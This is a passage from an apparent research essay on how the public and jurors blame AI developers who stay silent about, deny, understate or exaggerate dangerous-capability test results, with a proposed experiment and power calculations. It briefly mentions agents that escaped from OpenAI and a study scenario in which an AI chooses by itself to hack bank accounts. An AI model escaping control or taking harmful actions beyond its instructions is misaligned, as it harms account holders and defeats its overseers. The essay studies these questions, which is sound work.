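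The nonprofits treat the companies' warnings as admissions that the companies know their products are dangerous and can't control them. They don't accuse the companies of exaggerating. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write. Company leaders who said what they believed have therefore supplied some of the best evidence against themselves.

Suits like this could raise the cost of disclosure. If it rose from 30 to 55 in the table, silence and denial would again cost less, at 50 each, even with a 50% chance of discovery and a penalty of 100. A lawyer who read the complaint might reasonably advise a chief executive to stop giving probabilities of disaster in interviews.

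The same lawyer would probably want to keep the warning about insurance. Share prospectuses list risks partly to protect the company from investors who later claim they weren't warned, so leaving out a serious risk could be more dangerous than including it. Most of the other warnings in the complaint's opening pages are general remarks about the future, some of them more than ten years old, and are very different from a result on a hazardous-task test. The nonprofits also rely on the agents that escaped from OpenAI and on later incidents, which would have given them plenty to complain about even without the warnings.

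Sharing less information did not keep Meta out of the case either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a D+ for sharing information and gave Anthropic the highest grade, but both companies are defendants.

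## How the prediction could be tested directly

Researchers can't use a lawsuit or a share prospectus to separate the effect of a misstatement from the effects of harm, money and law. They could do this with an experiment, by writing several versions of one story that differ only in what the developer published. Participants in earlier experiments rated how much they blamed AI developers, but the researchers varied other things.

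### What experiments on AI harm show about developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. The fourth, with 159 participants, included the AI's developer. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system to beat its competitors even though its own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the user only asked the AI to make money quickly, the AI chose hacking by itself, and the developer hadn't tested the system properly.

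| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Developer knew and released it anyway | Developer didn't test properly |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the developer | 78 | 82 |
| How well the developer could foresee the harm | 81 | 62 |
| Blame for the user | 88 | 36 |
| Blame for the AI | 49 | 68 |

Participants thought the developer that had run the tests was much better able to foresee the harm, but they didn't blame it more. They gave the developer that skipped the tests 4 points more blame, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29). The 95% confidence interval, based on the published figures, runs from about 13 points more blame for the developer that skipped the tests to about 4 points more for the one that ran them.

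Any extra penalty for knowing therefore seems small, but the malicious user in the first version may have drawn blame away from the developer. Blame did shift between people in the second version, where average blame for the user fell from 50 to 36 when Carro and Lagnado added the developer. Participants who read the first version also weren't told whether the developer published its test results, so some may have assumed that it hadn't.

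In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two invented civil cases each, which produced 398 records. The jurors divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that built and deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

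The company's share of the fault depended heavily on what its product had done. In two of the four cases, the product hadn't contributed to the harm, and the company was assigned no fault in 88% of the records that the researchers checked for this. In the other two, the product leaked a manuscript or deleted a shop's data, and the company was assigned between 25% and 50% of the fault in 58% of the records checked.

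About 36% of jurors originally assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. When they had to move that fault elsewhere, they reassigned some of it to the victim or the user in 73% of those records. Part of this is rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's share. Even allowing for that, the company took on less than its proportional share in 27% of records.

One juror's answer bears indirectly on false reassurance. In the manuscript case, this juror raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had led the user to believe the data would be safe, though the case described no such assurance. Under the rule the juror had just learned, 51% was also the lowest share that let the victim collect all the damages from the company, so the assurance may have been an excuse that the juror expected to sound convincing.

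Neither study varied what the company told the public, so neither shows how people judge silence compared with false reassurance. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) did study explanations in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, but these were a hiring system's reasons for rejecting one applicant. The older experiments did compare lying with silence, but they involved individuals, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

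### The missing experiment

Each participant would read about one company that has built the invented model, which completes 60% of the hazardous tasks and has safeguards that block 90% of misuse attempts. The versions would differ in what the system card contains.

| Version | Hazardous tasks completed, according to the card | Misuse blocked, according to the card | Successful misuses readers expect per 1,000 attempts |
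|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disclosure | 60% | 90% | 60 |
| Silence | Test left out | 90% | 30 |
| Denial | 30%, "below our threshold" | 90% | 30 |
| False reassurance | 60% | 95% | 30 |
| Exaggeration | 90% | 90% | 90 |

These figures make every error the same size, because each inaccurate card leaves readers expecting 30 successful misuses too few or too many. The false reassurance is therefore a claim of 95%, because company B's original 99% would be a bigger error than the denial. For silence, the story has to include the readers' mistake, for instance that they assumed the new model was like the last one, which completed 30% of the tasks. This makes the silence more misleading than it might be in practice, so any remaining leniency towards it would be hard to dismiss.

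In every version, an internal memo gives the true figures, and the managers want to win a large contract before a competitor does. Fear of bad publicity wouldn't work as the shared motive, because it gives nobody a reason to exaggerate a danger. The company also applies the same protections each time, so denying the danger doesn't cause extra harm by letting the company avoid them. The story should use neutral words such as "left out" and "stated", since framing can change ratings by about as much as the effects under study.

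Half the participants would read that a hospital cut its own monitoring after reading the card, and that someone then got past the safeguards and shut down the hospital's computers for two days. The other half would read that no harm occurred. Exaggeration would be paired only with no harm, because a hospital that overestimates a danger has no reason to cut its monitoring. Half the participants would also read that the law requires developers to publish accurate results for every dangerous-capability test, and half that no law or promise requires this. The design would have 18 combinations.

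The test includes an honest disclosure condition because people may blame a company simply for releasing a dangerous model. In the insurer experiment, the ranking of the two lies reversed depending on which honest company they were compared with. In this test, the facts are the same for every company, so there is only one honest version to compare with.

### Blame, wrongness and penalties

Participants should rate blame, wrongness and the penalty the company deserves separately, because harm affects the three differently. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared how much people's judgments depend on what someone wanted, what they believed and what happened. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, describes a story from the study in which Jenny welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. How wrong people thought her action was depended on whether she wanted to burn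 her partner and whether she believed she would. Whether the partner got burned made almost no difference to wrongness, but it did affect blame.

*Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* also found that judgments of wrongness were the least sensitive to outcomes. The outcome affected blame about half as much when the same people judged both outcomes, but it affected punishment either way. It is therefore better for separate groups to judge each outcome, because people who read about a real developer rarely see the same conduct with a luckier ending. If people rate false reassurance as more wrong than silence even when nobody is hurt, they object to the dishonesty itself. If only the penalties differ, and only after the attack on the hospital, outcome bias is a more likely explanation.

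To help explain any gap, researchers should also ask participants what they think the company knew and wanted, even though the memo tells them, because people sometimes infer what someone was thinking from the outcome (Kupfer et al., 2026, *Mental states*). Participants should also say how far the company caused the readers' mistake, which would test the causal explanation that Cushman and Young support.

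Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the developer's blame at about 80 out of 100 in both versions, which leaves little room for a worse company to score higher. A milder harm would leave more room, as would asking participants to set a fine in dollars with no upper limit, though a few might name enormous sums.

### What each position predicts

In this table, "equal" means that average blame differs by less than 5 points out of 100.

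| Comparison | Silence is judged leniently | Concealment is judged severely | A duty removes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence and false reassurance, no duty | Less blame for silence | More blame for silence | Less blame for silence |
| Silence and false reassurance, duty stated | Less blame for silence | More blame for silence | Equal |
| Denial and false reassurance | Equal | More blame for denial | Equal |
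| Denial and exaggeration | Equal | More blame for denial | No prediction |
| Result that would refute it | With no duty, silence gets equal or more blame than false reassurance | Denial gets equal or less blame than false reassurance | With a duty stated, a gap of 5 points or more remains |

Without a duty, the first and third positions lead to the same prediction, so only the versions with a duty can distinguish them. If a duty halved the gap, each position would be partly right. People who hold the second position would also have to commit to a prediction before seeing the results. Otherwise, if false reassurance attracted as much blame as denial, they could reply that it also conceals a danger, and no result would count against them.

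None of the three positions depends on harm, so the order should be the same whether or not the hospital is attacked. If the order appeared only after an attack, all three would need revising.

The memo makes this a test of deliberate silence. A follow-up could leave out the memo and let participants guess why the test is missing, as most readers of a real card must. If participants blamed silence much less without the memo, that would suggest part of the leniency comes from doubt about the motive.

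### How many people it would take

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach that when comparing two groups at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people, or 15.7 ÷ d², where d is the effect size.

| What the experiment has to detect | People per group | Groups | Total |
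|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of d = 0.45 between silence and false reassurance | 78 | 2 | 156 |
| A gap of d = 0.25 between denial and exaggeration | 252 | 2 | 504 |
| A duty that shrinks a gap of 0.45 to nothing | 156 | 4 | 624 |
| A duty that halves a gap of 0.45 | 621 | 4 | 2,484 |
| No gap larger than 0.2 once a duty is stated | 430 | 2 | 860 |

With 100 people per group, as in the insurer experiment, the chance of detecting a gap of 0.25 is only about 42%. Even a gap of 0.45 may be optimistic for a company. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns that published effects tend to be too large. He cites a project that repeated 28 findings and got an average effect of 0.15, down from 0.6 in the original studies. The tennis and witness stories held up better when Jamison and colleagues repeated them.

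The rows about duties need more people because they test an interaction, which means testing whether one factor changes the effect of another. The statistics blog Data Colada explains that detecting an effect that disappears in one condition takes twice as many people per group and twice as many groups, so four times as many people in total. If the effect only halves, the study needs about 16 times as many people as the simple comparison. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) derives the same multiple. Psychology studies often have far fewer people than they need. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 published studies and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

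The last row matters most for the view that a duty removes the difference. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups are equal, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Brysbaert calculates that it takes 430 people per group to show that an effect is within 0.2 standard deviations of zero, which is 5 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 25.

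With 430 people in each of the 18 combinations, the experiment would need 7,740 participants. Carro and Lagnado paid £0.90 each for a similar task, so participants would cost about £7,000, or roughly £9,300 with the one-third platform fee that Nguyen and colleagues describe. A first study could drop the harm and compare only silence and false reassurance, with and without a duty. That would need 1,720 people and cost about £2,100, including the fee.

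### Adding an archive of real disclosures

An archive of real disclosures would show how regulators, journalists and customers react to companies they already have opinions about. Survey participants, by contrast, have nothing at stake and know only what they read in the story. Researchers could start with every system card and risk report that the main developers published over several years, then add corrections, complaints, lawsuits and penalties. Nguyen and colleagues mention two databases of AI incidents, AIID and AIAAIC, that could supply some of the cases.

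One team would label each misstatement using only the developer's documents and the evidence that later contradicted them. A second team would record the harm, any duty to disclose and the reaction. Separate teams would keep a famous lawsuit from influencing whether the first team labels a vague sentence as a denial. The researchers could then compare reactions to silence and false reassurance in cases with similar harm, although there may be too few such cases for a precise answer.

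The archive would have the same detection bias as a count of lawsuits, because it can't include omissions that nobody discovered. Incident databases could make the bias worse, since they mostly record cases in which something went wrong. Collecting more cases wouldn't remove the bias, but Illinois's audits might reduce it if auditors look for missing results even when nobody has complained, and publish what they find.
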